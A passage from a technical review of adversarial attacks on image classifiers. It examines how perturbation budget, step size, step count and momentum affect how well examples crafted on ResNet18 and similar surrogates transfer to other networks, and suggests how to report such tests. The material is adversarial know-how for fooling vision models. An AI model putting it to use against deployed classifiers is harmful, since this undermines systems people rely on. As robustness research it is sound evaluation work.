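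Targeted attacks can succeed less often as the budget grows. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested 18 ImageNet networks and found that targeted FGSM succeeded less than 3% of the time, with lower rates at larger budgets. A large step can push an image away from its true class without moving it into the target class.

### Transfer at two or more budgets

A larger perturbation budget can fool the target model much more often even when it barely raises the success rate on the surrogate. Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial examples from 1,000 random images on one Inception v3 network and tested them on another, trained from a different random initialization. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 increased the number of examples that fooled the first network by less than 1% for every attack they tried, but the number that also fooled the second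 rose by more than 20%.

Those increases are relative, and together they mean that the source-filtered transfer rate grew by at least 19% of its earlier value. For FGSM, that rate was 56% or 58% at 16/255, depending on the surrogate, so it was at most about 49% at 8/255. Based on the linear estimate, the two networks may differ because most images that fail on the surrogate do so at a very small budget, where agreement is complete, while the target needs several times as much. Success on the surrogate is therefore a poor guide to whether a budget is large enough for transfer.

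Newer attacks show a similar rise. Wang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Season*, ran MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM from five convolutional surrogates at both 8/255 and 16/255. MI-FGSM adds momentum to I-FGSM, so each step also draws on earlier gradients. DI-FGSM computes its gradients on randomly resized and padded copies of the image. Each figure is an average over eight targets, some of which are not convolutional.

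| Surrogate | MI-FGSM, 8/255 | MI-FGSM, 16/255 | DI-FGSM, 8/255 | DI-FGSM, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.0% | 65.8% | 66.0% | 79.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 53.2% | 67.7% | 64.1% | 78.4% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 46.2% | 60.5% | 61.5% | 77.4% |
| VGG-19 | 41.9% | 55.7% | 55.0% | 68.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 40.8% | 55.6% | 54.2% | 71.1% |

Doubling the budget added 13 to 17 points in every case. The true effect is probably somewhat larger, because Wang, Gao and Xu selected images that ResNet-50 classifies correctly, and the other networks may have misclassified some of them before the attack. All the surrogates except ResNet-50 are also among the eight targets. If their averages include attacks on the surrogate itself, which almost always succeed at either budget, the rise on the other seven targets is larger than the table shows.

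*Diversifying the High-level Features for better Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses ResNet18 as one of its targets. The other target shown here is ViT, a vision transformer. The study combined MI-FGSM with three methods that modify the surrogate (SGM, Ghost and DHF) and averaged the results over three large surrogates. Every image was correctly classified before the attack, so the rates are clean-corrected.

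| Method | ResNet18, 8/255 | ResNet18, 16/255 | ViT, 8/255 | ViT, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGM | 39.3% | 64.8% | 14.0% | 29.1% |
| Ghost | 34.7% | 67.3% | 12.5% | 28.0% |
| DHF | 41.4% | 71.9% | 19.0% | 35.2% |

The larger budget added 26 to 33 percentage points on ResNet18 but only 15 or 16 on the transformer. The transformer's rates grew more in relative terms, roughly doubling. Because "transfer doubled" and "transfer rose by 15 points" can describe the same result, a reader needs the rates at both budgets to judge it.

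The drop can be even steeper at smaller budgets. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that the best attack they tested from an ordinary ResNet-50 lost four-fifths of its transfer rate when the budget fell from 16/255 to 4/255. On most of the images where it could transfer, it evidently needed a budget above 4/255.

Su and colleagues tested I-FGSM with larger budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on the 0–1 scale (about 26/255, 51/255 and 77/255) on all 306 pairings of their 18 networks. Transfer improved as the budget grew for both I-FGSM and FGSM, with no sign of the reversal that one-step attacks show on the network they were made on. But perturbations this large also do general damage to an image, and without a noise control it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from weaknesses the networks share.

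A limited search found no published curve of transfer rate against budget with ResNet18 as the only surrogate. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) attacks ResNet18 together with three other surrogates, at a budget of 8/255. Transfer rates rose with the budget by a similar amount for all five of Wang, Gao and Xu's convolutional surrogates, so they would probably do the same for ResNet18. The steepness of its curve, particularly below 8/255, has yet to be measured.

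### A study in which the budget barely mattered

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the findings above. It tested seven attacks on seven networks, using four sets of medical images that covered tissue samples, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. The budgets were 2/255, 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. Across these budgets, the average success rate for transfer between convolutional networks rose only from 75.5% to 79.0%. For transfer between transformers, it ranged from 91.4% to 92.8%. Curl and colleagues conclude that an attack's success is largely independent of the size of its perturbation.

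One possible reason is saturation. If a budget of 2/255 already causes errors on nearly every image, a larger budget can cause few more. This could apply to the transformers, whose error rate on the chest X-rays was 100%. It fits the convolutional networks less well. Attacks made directly on those networks succeeded about 93% to 94% of the time, so the transfer rate could still have risen by about 15 points.

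The attack settings could also flatten the curve of transfer rate against budget. Curl and colleagues ran their iterative attacks for ten steps but do not give the step size. A pixel cannot move further than the step size times the number of steps, so with a fixed step of 1/255, for example, every budget above 10/255 would produce the same image. This explanation is less likely because FGSM, which has no separate step size, had nearly the same average transfer rate as the iterative attacks. Measured image quality also fell as the budget grew, so the perturbations were getting larger.

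The flat curve more likely comes from how success is counted. Curl and colleagues define success as the share of inputs a network misclassifies after the attack, including any it would have misclassified without the attack. They tested networks trained on ImageNet "without fine-tuning" them on the medical images. An ImageNet network has no output for a type of tissue or a retinal disease. If it gets a new output layer and no further training, its answers are close to guesses, and guessing among seven kinds of skin lesion would be wrong about 86% of the time. This explanation is an inference, because the paper does not report the error on clean images.

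A high clean error flattens the curve because the attack can add errors only on images that the target would otherwise classify correctly. The next table applies the correction used for Lin and Long's figures to show what the published rise from 75.5% to 79.0% would mean at different clean errors.

| Assumed clean error | Clean-corrected rate at 2/255 | Clean-corrected rate at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
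| 0% | 76% | 79% |
| 50% | 51% | 58% |
| 70% | 18% | 30% |
| 75% | 2% | 16% |

At a clean error of 75%, an eightfold increase in transfer would look like a nearly flat line. Kurakin and colleagues counted both ways, and their results show the same inflation on a smaller scale. At 16/255, their many-step attack towards the least likely class had a source-filtered rate of 13% between the two Inception v3 networks, but an error rate under attack of 32%. The clean error of 22% accounts for nearly all of the difference.

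Other figures in the medical study also suggest a high clean error. Inception-v3 misclassified 81.2% to 82.4% of the transferred examples whichever network they came from, and ResNet-50 misclassified 72.0% to 73.5%. The six attacks that use a single surrogate all averaged between 80.5% and 81.4%. If the attack caused most of the errors, these rates should vary more with the surrogate and the attack. Errors that the target would make without any attack would produce this pattern, because they depend only on the target and the images.

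Curl and colleagues also report near-zero correlations between success and perturbation size across all 3,500 combinations of settings. But the average success rate for transfer between convolutional networks ranged from 52.8% on one dataset to 95.4% on another. Differences that large between datasets can keep a pooled correlation near zero even if the rate rises with ε for every pair of networks.

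Testing the unaltered images would settle the question by adding the missing point at ε = 0. Until then, the study is weak evidence against the rise in transfer rate that others measured on correctly classified images.

### Why researchers are moving to smaller budgets

In 2023, Wang, Zhang and colleagues called 16/255 the general setting for transfer attacks and 8/255 an option that some studies used. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from 16/255 towards 8/255 and even 4/255. It uses 4/255 for untargeted attacks on ImageNet and keeps 16/255 for targeted attacks, which are harder. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) uses 0.03, just under 8/255.

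The shift away from 16/255 is far from complete. Wang, Ge and colleagues still describe it as common practice in their 2026 benchmark, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues call it the commonly used protocol. Wang, Gao and Xu use it for their main results.

One reason to test smaller budgets is that strong attacks can already fool a target on nearly every image at 16/255. In Wang, Gao and Xu's main test, DI-FGSM from ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-101 on 98.4% of images and DenseNet-121 on 98.2%. Their addition to the attack raised each rate by less than half a percentage point, and no method could have raised either by more than two. Differences between attacks are easier to see at 4/255. Zheng and colleagues tested twenty attacks at that budget, each using five surrogates or models derived from them, and the average rates on ordinary convolutional targets ranged from 40.4% to 82.9%.

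A smaller budget is also closer to those used to test defended networks. RobustBench, a public benchmark for such networks, allows 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images with ten classes. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) uses both limits, so its transfer attacks can change an image by as much as the attacks used to rate the defences.

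Visibility is the other common reason, but researchers disagree about it. Curl and colleagues call 2/255 nearly imperceptible and 32/255 clearly visible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues find their examples at 8/255 and 16/255 remarkably similar to the originals, whereas Wang, Zheng and colleagues consider 16/255 too damaging. These are the researchers' own judgements, not results of tests with viewers. Visibility also depends heavily on the picture, since a pattern that disappears in grass or gravel may stand out against a clear sky.

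Transfer rates from different years are hard to compare because the perturbation budgets have shifted. A newer attack that reaches 50% at 4/255 may be much stronger than an older one that reached 70% at 16/255.

### Budgets and image size

An L∞ budget limits each pixel value separately and takes no account of how many there are. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, does. If all n values change by the full ε, the L2 norm reaches its maximum:

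largest L2 norm = ε · √n

A 32 by 32 colour image, the size used in CIFAR-10, has 3,072 values, and the square root of that number is about 55. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the square root is about 388.

| Budget | Largest L2 norm, 32 × 32 | Largest L2 norm, 224 × 224 | Lowest PSNR, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 3.0 | 42 dB |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 6.1 | 36 dB |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 | 30 dB |
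| 16/255 | 3.48 | 24.3 | 24 dB |
| 32/255 | 6.96 | 48.7 | 18 dB |

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is a logarithmic measure of the average squared change, and a lower value means a more distorted image. Each doubling of the budget lowers the minimum possible PSNR by about 6 decibels. FGSM comes close to the maximum distortion the budget allows because it changes nearly every value by the full budget. An iterative attack often distorts the image less because some of its steps cancel, so reporting the L2 norm or PSNR as well as ε shows how much of the budget an attack used.

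The same ε allows an L2 norm seven times as large on a 224 by 224 image as on a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image. To match the L2 norm of an 8/255 attack on CIFAR-10, a tester would need an ε of about 1.1/255 at 224 by 224. Neither matching ε nor matching the L2 norm makes the two tests equally hard, because the effect on the target also depends on the target's gradient.

Suppose someone enlarges a small image by turning each pixel into a block of 49 identical ones, and the network first averages every block. Each new pixel has 1/49 of the original pixel's influence on the output, so the L1 norm of the gradient stays the same and ε has the same effect as before, even though the perturbation's L2 norm is seven times larger. If the network instead reads fine detail in the larger image, the attacker can push neighbouring pixels in opposite directions and affect the output with each of them. The gradient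 may then have a much larger L1 norm, in which case the same ε changes the output more.

A transfer rate at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 does not predict the rate at 8/255 on ImageNet, because the datasets differ in image size, in their classes and in the networks that researchers train on them. Correcting for image size alone would not make the rates comparable.

### Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation

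Minimum-norm attacks have no fixed budget. They search for the smallest change that makes the surrogate misclassify an input, and the tester reports the size of that change instead of a success rate. Szegedy and colleagues made their first adversarial examples this way.

Su and colleagues used the approach to compare 18 networks, searching for the smallest budget at which I-FGSM could make each network predict a randomly chosen class for a given image. More accurate networks generally required a smaller budget. On a line fitted to six of the networks, the required budget fell by about 0.02 (5/255) for each halving of the classification error. This budget measures how easily an attacker with full access to a network can fool it. It leaves out sign agreement, so it does not show how easily examples made on ResNet18 would fool the same network.

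Minimum-norm examples usually transfer poorly, probably because a perturbation just large enough to fool the surrogate is too small to fool the target. By the linear estimate in the worked example above, an attack that stopped as soon as it fooled a surrogate with the same margin and gradient norm as the target would use about 1/255. The target, with an agreement of 0.1, would need ten times that. Su and colleagues found that the Carlini–Wagner attack, a widely used minimum-norm method, transferred worst of the four untargeted attacks they compared. Setting the attack to continue until the wrong class led by a fixed amount improved transfer slightly, but I-FGSM still transferred better.

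### What a curve adds to a single rate

An evaluator can test the same images at several budgets and plot the transfer rate against ε. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports results in this form for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with separate curves for white-box, transfer and query-based attacks. Two targets with the same rate at 16/255 may differ greatly at 4/255, which a test at 16/255 alone would not show.

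The ranking of attacks can also change with the budget. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' results, SGM's success rate against ResNet18 was 4.6 points higher than Ghost's at 8/255 but 2.5 points lower at 16/255. With 1,000 images, the 2.5-point gap could be due to chance. Even so, testing only one of these budgets could have made either method look better.

For ResNet18, budgets of 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 would cover the range in common use. A budget of 0 gives the clean error, which would have resolved the doubt about the medical study. A second curve for random noise shows the budget at which general damage to the image begins to affect the error rate.

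The evaluator has to make new examples at each budget, because an iterative attack with a larger budget produces a different pattern, not just a larger version of the same one. An image may therefore fool the target at 8/255 but not at 16/255, and a few such reversals don't indicate a mistake.

The step size or the number of steps also has to change with the budget. Wang, Gao and Xu kept ten steps and set the step size to a tenth of ε. Kurakin and colleagues kept the step size fixed and doubled the number of steps between 8/255 and 16/255. Both rules let a pixel change by the full ε, but they produce different attacks, so a curve of transfer rate against ε should be labeled with the rule used.

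## Step size and number of steps: when coarser attacks transfer better

An attacker with a budget of 16/255 can spend it in one step, as FGSM does, or in many small ones. Researchers have often reported that the single step transfers better, even though many small steps fool the surrogate far more reliably. Papers that discuss this tend to mix three different claims:

- One step transfers better than many.
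- Larger steps transfer better than smaller ones when the number of steps is the same.
- Fewer steps transfer better than more when the step size is the same.

The evidence supports the claim that larger steps improve transfer, but contradicts the claim that taking fewer steps does. Single-step attacks transfer better than multi-step attacks in several studies, but mostly in those where the total length of the multi-step attack's steps is little more than the perturbation budget.

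### One step against many

Kurakin and colleagues made the comparison in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, with a budget of 16/255. Their iterative attacks took twenty steps of 1/255. The table shows the results for examples made on one Inception v3 network and tested on another.

| Attack | Error rate on the surrogate | Source-filtered transfer rate | Error rate under attack on the target |
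|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| I-FGSM | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 100% | 13% | 32% |

FGSM leads I-FGSM by ten points on the source-filtered rate but by one point on the error rate. Most of the ten-point gap arises because the source-filtered rate is computed over a different number of images for each attack. The rate here counts only images that the surrogate classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it. With a clean error of about 22%, that leaves roughly 430 of the 1,000 images for FGSM and 560 for I-FGSM. FGSM fooled both networks on about 240 images (56% of 430), and I-FGSM on about 260 (46% of 560). In the opposite transfer direction, the same calculation gives about 255 for FGSM and 235 for I-FGSM.

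The filter favours the weaker attack because the images that FGSM flips are probably the easier ones, which other networks also get wrong more often. I-FGSM flips those images and some harder ones, which lower its average transfer rate.

FGSM keeps a small lead when all four networks tested by Kurakin and colleagues are included. Averaged over the twelve pairings of surrogate and target, it leads by about 15 points on the source-filtered rate and 5 points on the error rate. Correcting for clean error would widen the 5-point gap to about 6 points.

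The attack towards the least likely class transfers poorly however transfer is counted. But its 13% result is weak evidence about the effect of the number of steps, because the attack also has a different aim from FGSM. It pushes each image towards one particular class, while FGSM only pushes it away from the true one.

In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues avoided both counting problems by using 1,000 images that every network classified correctly and counting all the adversarial examples, including those that failed on the surrogate. The budget was again 16/255, with ten steps of 1.6/255 for I-FGSM. Over the twelve pairings of their four ordinarily trained networks, the average success rate was 28.6% for FGSM and 24.2% for I-FGSM. FGSM did better in ten pairings, and the exceptions were attacks on Inception v3 from two closely related networks.

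The gap is much larger in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, who used the same budget, step size and number of steps with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to I-FGSM, is included here for later comparison.

| Network | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 49.2% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% | 57.9% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2% | 33.6% | 53.4% |
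| Inception-v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% | 37.4% |

FGSM leads I-FGSM by 15 to 18 points on the three convolutional targets, but by only 2 to 4 points on the benchmark's four transformers. The gap on the convolutional targets is far larger than sampling error on 1,000 images could explain.

FGSM fooled VGG-16 more often than ResNet-50, even though ResNet-50 supplied the gradient. VGG-16 may have a higher clean error, which these rates include. It may also be more sensitive to general image damage, and FGSM does as much of that as the budget allows. A random-noise control would show how much of FGSM's lead comes from damage unrelated to ResNet-50's gradient.

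Resizing may also widen FGSM's lead over I-FGSM. In *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made examples at 299 by 299 pixels and shrank them to 224 by 224 for one target, DenseNet-161. FGSM beat I-FGSM by about 20 points on average on that target, compared with about 9 points on the targets that took the images at full size. Shrinking may weaken I-FGSM's perturbations more than FGSM's, or DenseNet-161 may differ from the other networks for some unrelated reason.

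### The overfitting explanation

Kurakin and colleagues suggested, without testing the idea, that iterative attacks overfit to the surrogate's parameters. In training, a network overfits when it learns details of its training images that do not hold for new ones. An attacker adjusts pixels instead of weights, and the surrogate corresponds to the training data and the target to the new data.

Dong and colleagues argue that FGSM "underfits" because it cannot correct its direction during its one large step, so the surrogate often still classifies the image correctly. I-FGSM recomputes the gradient at each step and always moves in the direction that increases the loss, so it can end at a poor local maximum, where the surrogate's loss is higher than anywhere nearby. That peak exists only because of the surrogate's particular weights, so another network may not have one there.

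The explanation is plausible because an iterative attack usually fools the surrogate long before it stops. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a 100% success rate after two steps with ResNet18 as the surrogate. Further steps raise the loss on images the surrogate already misclassifies, and they may do so through quirks that no other network shares.

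If extra steps cause overfitting, transfer should fall as the attacker adds more steps of the same size. To test this, an experimenter has to keep the step size fixed while changing the number of steps. Many papers have instead set the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps:

α = ε / T

Under this rule, T steps can never take a pixel beyond the budget, so the attack does not need to clip the perturbation. But adding steps also makes each one smaller, so an experiment that follows the rule can't show whether a change in transfer comes from the number of steps or their size.

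### Changing one setting at a time

Zhang, Benz and colleagues varied the step size and the number of steps separately in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*. They made examples on ResNet-50 from 1,000 images, with a budget of 16/255, and tested them on several other networks. Transfer improved with more steps at a fixed step size, then levelled off. It also improved with larger steps at a fixed number of steps, most clearly when that number was small. With enough steps, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM.

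In these results, extra steps of the same size improved transfer, which contradicts the simple form of the overfitting explanation. Zhang, Benz and colleagues still call I-FGSM's weakness "overfitting", but they attribute it to the small step size.

They also recorded where the true class ranked among the target's 1,000 class scores, since an attack that pushes it to 40th place is stronger than one that pushes it to second. On average, the true class fell only to about 15th after twenty steps of 1/255, but to about 40th with larger steps. Larger steps therefore changed the target's scores more and also flipped more labels.

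A comparison between papers suggests the same thing. In their main tests, Zhang, Benz and colleagues used twenty steps of 4/255, and Wang, Ge and colleagues used ten steps of 1.6/255. Both groups ran I-FGSM on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and took their images from the same public set of 1,000.

| Target | Ten steps of 1.6/255 | Twenty steps of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 36.5% | 76.4% |
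| MobileNet-v2 | 33.6% | 77.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 17.7% | 34.8% |

The longer, coarser attack transferred about twice as often. Some of that difference may come from the models rather than the steps. The VGG-16 in the right-hand column includes batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, and the two groups may have used different ResNet-50 weights.

Gao and colleagues tested step size separately, keeping ten steps and the budget of 16/255 while multiplying the usual step of 1.6/255 by factors from 1 to 10. The largest step therefore equalled the whole budget. Larger steps generally improved I-FGSM's transfer from Inception v3 to four other ordinary networks. The gain levelled off at high factors, and for some attacks transfer then declined. Large steps worked poorly with DI-FGSM, for example, possibly because its random resizing already makes the gradient vary from step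 to step.

### Why some studies found that fewer steps were better

In two studies where transfer fell as steps were added, the steps also became smaller. Su and colleagues reported that I-FGSM usually transferred better with fewer iterations across their 18 ImageNet networks. Each iteration moved a pixel by ε/T, so runs with fewer iterations also had larger steps, and either difference could explain the result equally well.

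Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran the same kind of test with ResNet18 as the surrogate, so their experiment is the most relevant here. They used a budget of 16/255, one to five steps, and five targets: ResNet-101, ResNeXt-50, DenseNet-121 and two transformers. FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM with four or five steps. They concluded that the gradient's direction near the clean image is more useful for attacking other networks than its direction further away.

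They reached this conclusion partly because every update in a given run has the same size, so only the directions seem to differ. But the direction of each step also affects the size of the final perturbation. With two steps of ε/2, a pixel whose gradient changes sign returns to its original value. With five steps of ε/5, a pixel that moves up three times and down twice ends only ε/5 from where it started. FGSM would have moved both pixels by the full ε. The decline could therefore come from less useful directions, smaller perturbations or both.

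Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried shrinking the steps during the attack, which gives more weight to the directions near the clean image. Four such schedules improved transfer by 2.7% to 3.0% on average, but none matched FGSM. The improvement fits their explanation, but it could also arise because shrinking steps cancel each other less. Under their exponential schedule, the first step alone uses about 63% of the budget, and the later steps are too small to undo it.

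### How steps cancel

Zhang, Benz and colleagues found that transfer rose and fell with the L2 norm of the perturbation. The step settings affect this norm, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that an attack takes ten steps of ε/10, and that the gradient keeps the same sign throughout for 60% of the pixel values. These values move by the full ε. For the other 40%, seven steps go one way and three go the other, so the net movement is only 0.4ε.

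FGSM moves every value by ε. The L2 norm of the iterative perturbation, as a fraction of FGSM's, is

√(0.6 × 1² + 0.4 × 0.4²) = √0.664 ≈ 0.81

The iterative attack therefore has the same budget as FGSM but only 81% of its L2 norm. Doubling the number of steps to twenty, with the same 7-to-3 split, gives fourteen steps one way and six the other. The net movement is now eight steps of ε/10, or 0.8ε, and the norm rises to

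√(0.6 × 1² + 0.4 × 0.8²) = √0.856 ≈ 0.93

Doubling the step size instead has the same effect, because four steps of ε/5 also add up to 0.8ε. Doubling the number of steps while halving their size does not have this effect, because eight steps of ε/20 still add up to 0.4ε.

| Step size | Steps | Net movement of the mixed pixels | L2 norm compared with FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 (FGSM) | ε | 100% |
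| ε/10 | 10 | 0.4ε | 81% |
| ε/10 | 20 | up to 0.8ε | up to 93% |
| ε/5 | 10 | up to 0.8ε | up to 93% |
| ε/20 | 20 | 0.4ε | 81% |

The values in the table are upper limits ("up to") because clipping can remove some of the movement. In the attack with ten steps of ε/5, a pixel that takes its three downward steps first falls to −0.6ε and then climbs to 0.8ε. A pixel that takes its seven upward steps first reaches the edge of the budget after five, loses the other two to clipping, and then drops to 0.4ε. The actual norm for this pattern therefore lies between 81% and 93% of FGSM's.

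The amount of cancelling depends on the gradient, but the attack's settings determine how much of it the attack can tolerate. A useful measure is the step size times the number of steps, divided by the budget. I will call this the travel ratio, since it has no standard name.

 

| Study | Budget | Step size | Steps | Travel ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 16/255 | 1.6/255 | 10 | 1 |
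| Wang, Ge and colleagues | 16/255 | 1.6/255 | 10 | 1 |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | 16/255 | ε/T | 1 to 5 | 1 |
| Kurakin and colleagues | 16/255 | 1/255 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Gao and colleagues | 16/255 | 1.6/255 to 16/255 | 10 | 1 to 10 |
| Zhang, Benz and colleagues, main tests | 16/255 | 4/255 | 20 | 5 |

When the step size times the number of steps equals the budget (a ratio of 1), a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if all its steps go the same way. At a ratio of 1.25 with twenty steps, it can still reach the edge if up to two steps go the wrong way. The studies that found FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM mostly used ratios of 1 or 1.25, so they compared a full-sized FGSM perturbation with a smaller I-FGSM one.

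Lin and Long's PGD attack on ResNet18 also had a ratio of 1, with twenty steps of 0.2/255 and a budget of 4/255. A coarser attack with the same budget may therefore transfer at higher rates than the clean-corrected 11% to 27% estimated from their figures.

### Why the norm is not the whole cause

The L2 norm alone does not determine transfer, as Zhang, Benz and colleagues point out. Their I-FGSm eventually transferred better than FGSM, which already has nearly the largest norm the budget allows. Random noise that moves every pixel by the full budget has the same norm as FGSM but typically causes far fewer errors.

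The linear estimate of the target's margin helps to separate the effect of how far the pixels move from the effect of how well the directions suit the target. In the invented example, pixel values move by 0.76ε on average, because 60% move by ε and 40% by 0.4ε. If I-FGSM's directions suited the target as well as FGSM's do, I-FGSM at 16/255 would lower the margin about as much as FGSM at 12/255.

The real loss may be smaller. A pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign on the surrogate may have little consistent effect on the target either, so moving it less would make little difference. Extra steps can also improve the directions, because the attack recomputes the gradient after the other pixels have moved. That could explain why I-FGSM overtakes FGSM once its perturbation is nearly as large.

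Long, coarse attacks also cast some doubt on the idea that directions near the clean image transfer best. With steps of 4/255 and a budget of 16/255, a pixel can move from one end of its allowed range to the other in eight steps. Over twenty steps, later gradients can overwrite the changes made by earlier ones, yet transfer improved. Each early step may still help transfer more than a later one, but an attack evidently does not have to preserve the early directions to transfer well.

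### How momentum steadies the direction

Momentum reduces cancelling without making the steps larger. MI-FGSM, which Dong and colleagues introduced, keeps a running sum of the gradients and moves each pixel according to the sign of that sum:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The decay factor μ controls how much weight earlier gradients keep. At μ = 0, the method is the same as I-FGSM. At μ = 1, the value Dong and colleagues used, all the gradients so far count equally. The method divides each gradient by its L1 norm to put them all on the same scale, since their sizes vary a lot between steps.

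The next table follows one pixel value through five steps of ε/5, with invented gradient entries that are the same for both attacks.

| Step | Gradient entry | I-FGSM moves | Running sum | MI-FGSM moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | up | +4 | up |
| 2 | +1 | up | +5 | up |
| 3 | −2 | down | +3 | up |
| 4 | +1 | up | +4 | up |
| 5 | −1 | down | +3 | up |

I-FGSM ends only ε/5 above the original value, while MI-FGSM reaches the full ε. MI-FGSM's running sum also gives a strong early gradient more influence than a weak later one, whereas I-FGSM gives them equal weight.

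In the tests by Dong and colleagues, momentum raised the average transfer rate between ordinary networks from 24.2% to 52.4%, while FGSM reached 28.6%. MI-FGSM's perturbations cannot have been larger than FGSM's, so most of its lead must come from better directions. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, that lead was only 3 to 5 percentage points on the convolutional targets. Both studies used the same budget, step size and number of steps, so the difference probably comes from the networks, their weights or the images.

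Gao and colleagues found that larger steps had no obvious effect on MI-FGSM. This would be expected if momentum already keeps most pixels moving in one direction, because they would then reach the edge of the budget even with small steps. A related method from Zhang, Liu and colleagues averages all earlier gradients and increases the step size during the attack. It raised I-FGSM's average success rate by 19.4 points, to 92.5%.

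### Targeted attacks need many steps

A single step rarely works for a targeted attack, even on the surrogate. The direction that raises the target class's score above all the others changes as the image changes, so the attack must keep recomputing it. Su and colleagues found that targeted I-FGSM did well with only ten iterations on every network they tested.

Targeted transfer attacks typically use many more steps than untargeted ones. Wang, Ge and colleagues use 300 steps for targeted attacks and 10 for untargeted ones, and Zhang, Benz and colleagues use 200 and 20. Even with 200 steps, plain targeted I-FGSM from ResNet-50 succeeded on no more than 1% of images on any of five other networks, compared with 92.4% on the surrogate. Adding momentum, random resizing and smoothed gradients raised the transfer rates to between 3.4% and 41.3%. Targeted and untargeted attacks should therefore have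 separate default step counts.

### What a report should state

"I-FGSM at 16/255" does not describe an attack precisely enough for someone else to repeat it. A report of a transfer rate should also give:

- the step size and the number of steps, in the same units as the budget
- whether the step size changed when the number of steps did
- whether the attack began at a random point, and how many starts it used
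- the decay factor, if the attack used momentum, and any other change to the gradient
- the loss, and for a targeted attack, how the tester chose the class
- the average L2 norm of the saved perturbations
- how the tester counted successes.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues note that transfer tests allow a single attempt, which is why researchers in this area usually prefer I-FGSM to PGD. Using the target model to choose the best of several random starts, or the best step size, would amount to querying it.

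The tester can instead choose the step size and number of steps on a separate network and then keep them fixed. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting transfer rate against iterations, which also shows whether the rate had levelled off. Stopping I-FGSM too early makes it a weak baseline, which can make a new attack look better than it is.

The published test on ResNet18 changed the step size and the number of steps together, so the effect of each is still unmeasured. Four runs on the same images would separate them: (1) ten steps of ε/10, (2) twenty steps of ε/10, (3) ten steps of ε/5 and (4) twenty steps of ε/20. If cancelling explains most of the difference, runs 2 and 3 should transfer better than run 1, and run 4 should transfer about as well as run 1. If extra steps cause overfitting, runs 2 and 4 should both transfer worse than run 1.

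## Which architectures the examples fool

Examples made on ResNet18 usually fool other convolutional networks more often than vision transformers, but there are several exceptions, and the size of the difference depends heavily on the attack. In one benchmark using ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18, a standard transformer misclassified 14.5% of the examples made with a basic attack and 90.6% of those made with the strongest attack. A useful test therefore needs more than one attack, and target models that differ from the surrogate to varying degrees.

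### Choosing the targets

The table lists five kinds of target for ResNet18, roughly from the most similar to the least.

| Kind of target | Examples | What differs from ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, retrained | ResNet18 with other weights | Only the weights |
| Same family, another depth | ResNet-34, ResNet-101 | The number of layers, and sometimes the type of block |
| Other convolutional families | VGG, Inception, DenseNet, MobileNet | How the convolutions connect |
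| Hybrids | Visformer | Attention replaces some of the convolutions |
| Transformers | ViT, DeiT, Swin, PiT | Attention does most of the work |

Attention is an operation that lets each part of an image draw on information from other parts, however far apart they are. The main families work as follows:

- AlexNet has five convolutional layers, the first two with large filters, followed by layers that connect every input to every output.
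- VGG networks are deeper stacks of small convolutions, with no skip connections.
- Inception networks, which include GoogLeNet, send the same input through parallel branches with different filter sizes and stack the results.
- DenseNets connect each layer in a block to all the later layers in that block.
- MobileNets split each convolution into two cheaper operations so that they can run on phones.
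- ViT cuts the image into patches and applies attention across all of them. DeiT and BEiT use the same architecture with different training.
- Swin restricts attention to small windows, and PiT merges patches as the network gets deeper.
- Visformer uses convolutions in its early layers and attention in its later ones.

Some networks don't fit neatly into the table's categories. ConvNeXt is purely convolutional but includes design features from transformers. MLP-Mixer and ResMLP divide the image into patches but use neither convolutions nor attention.

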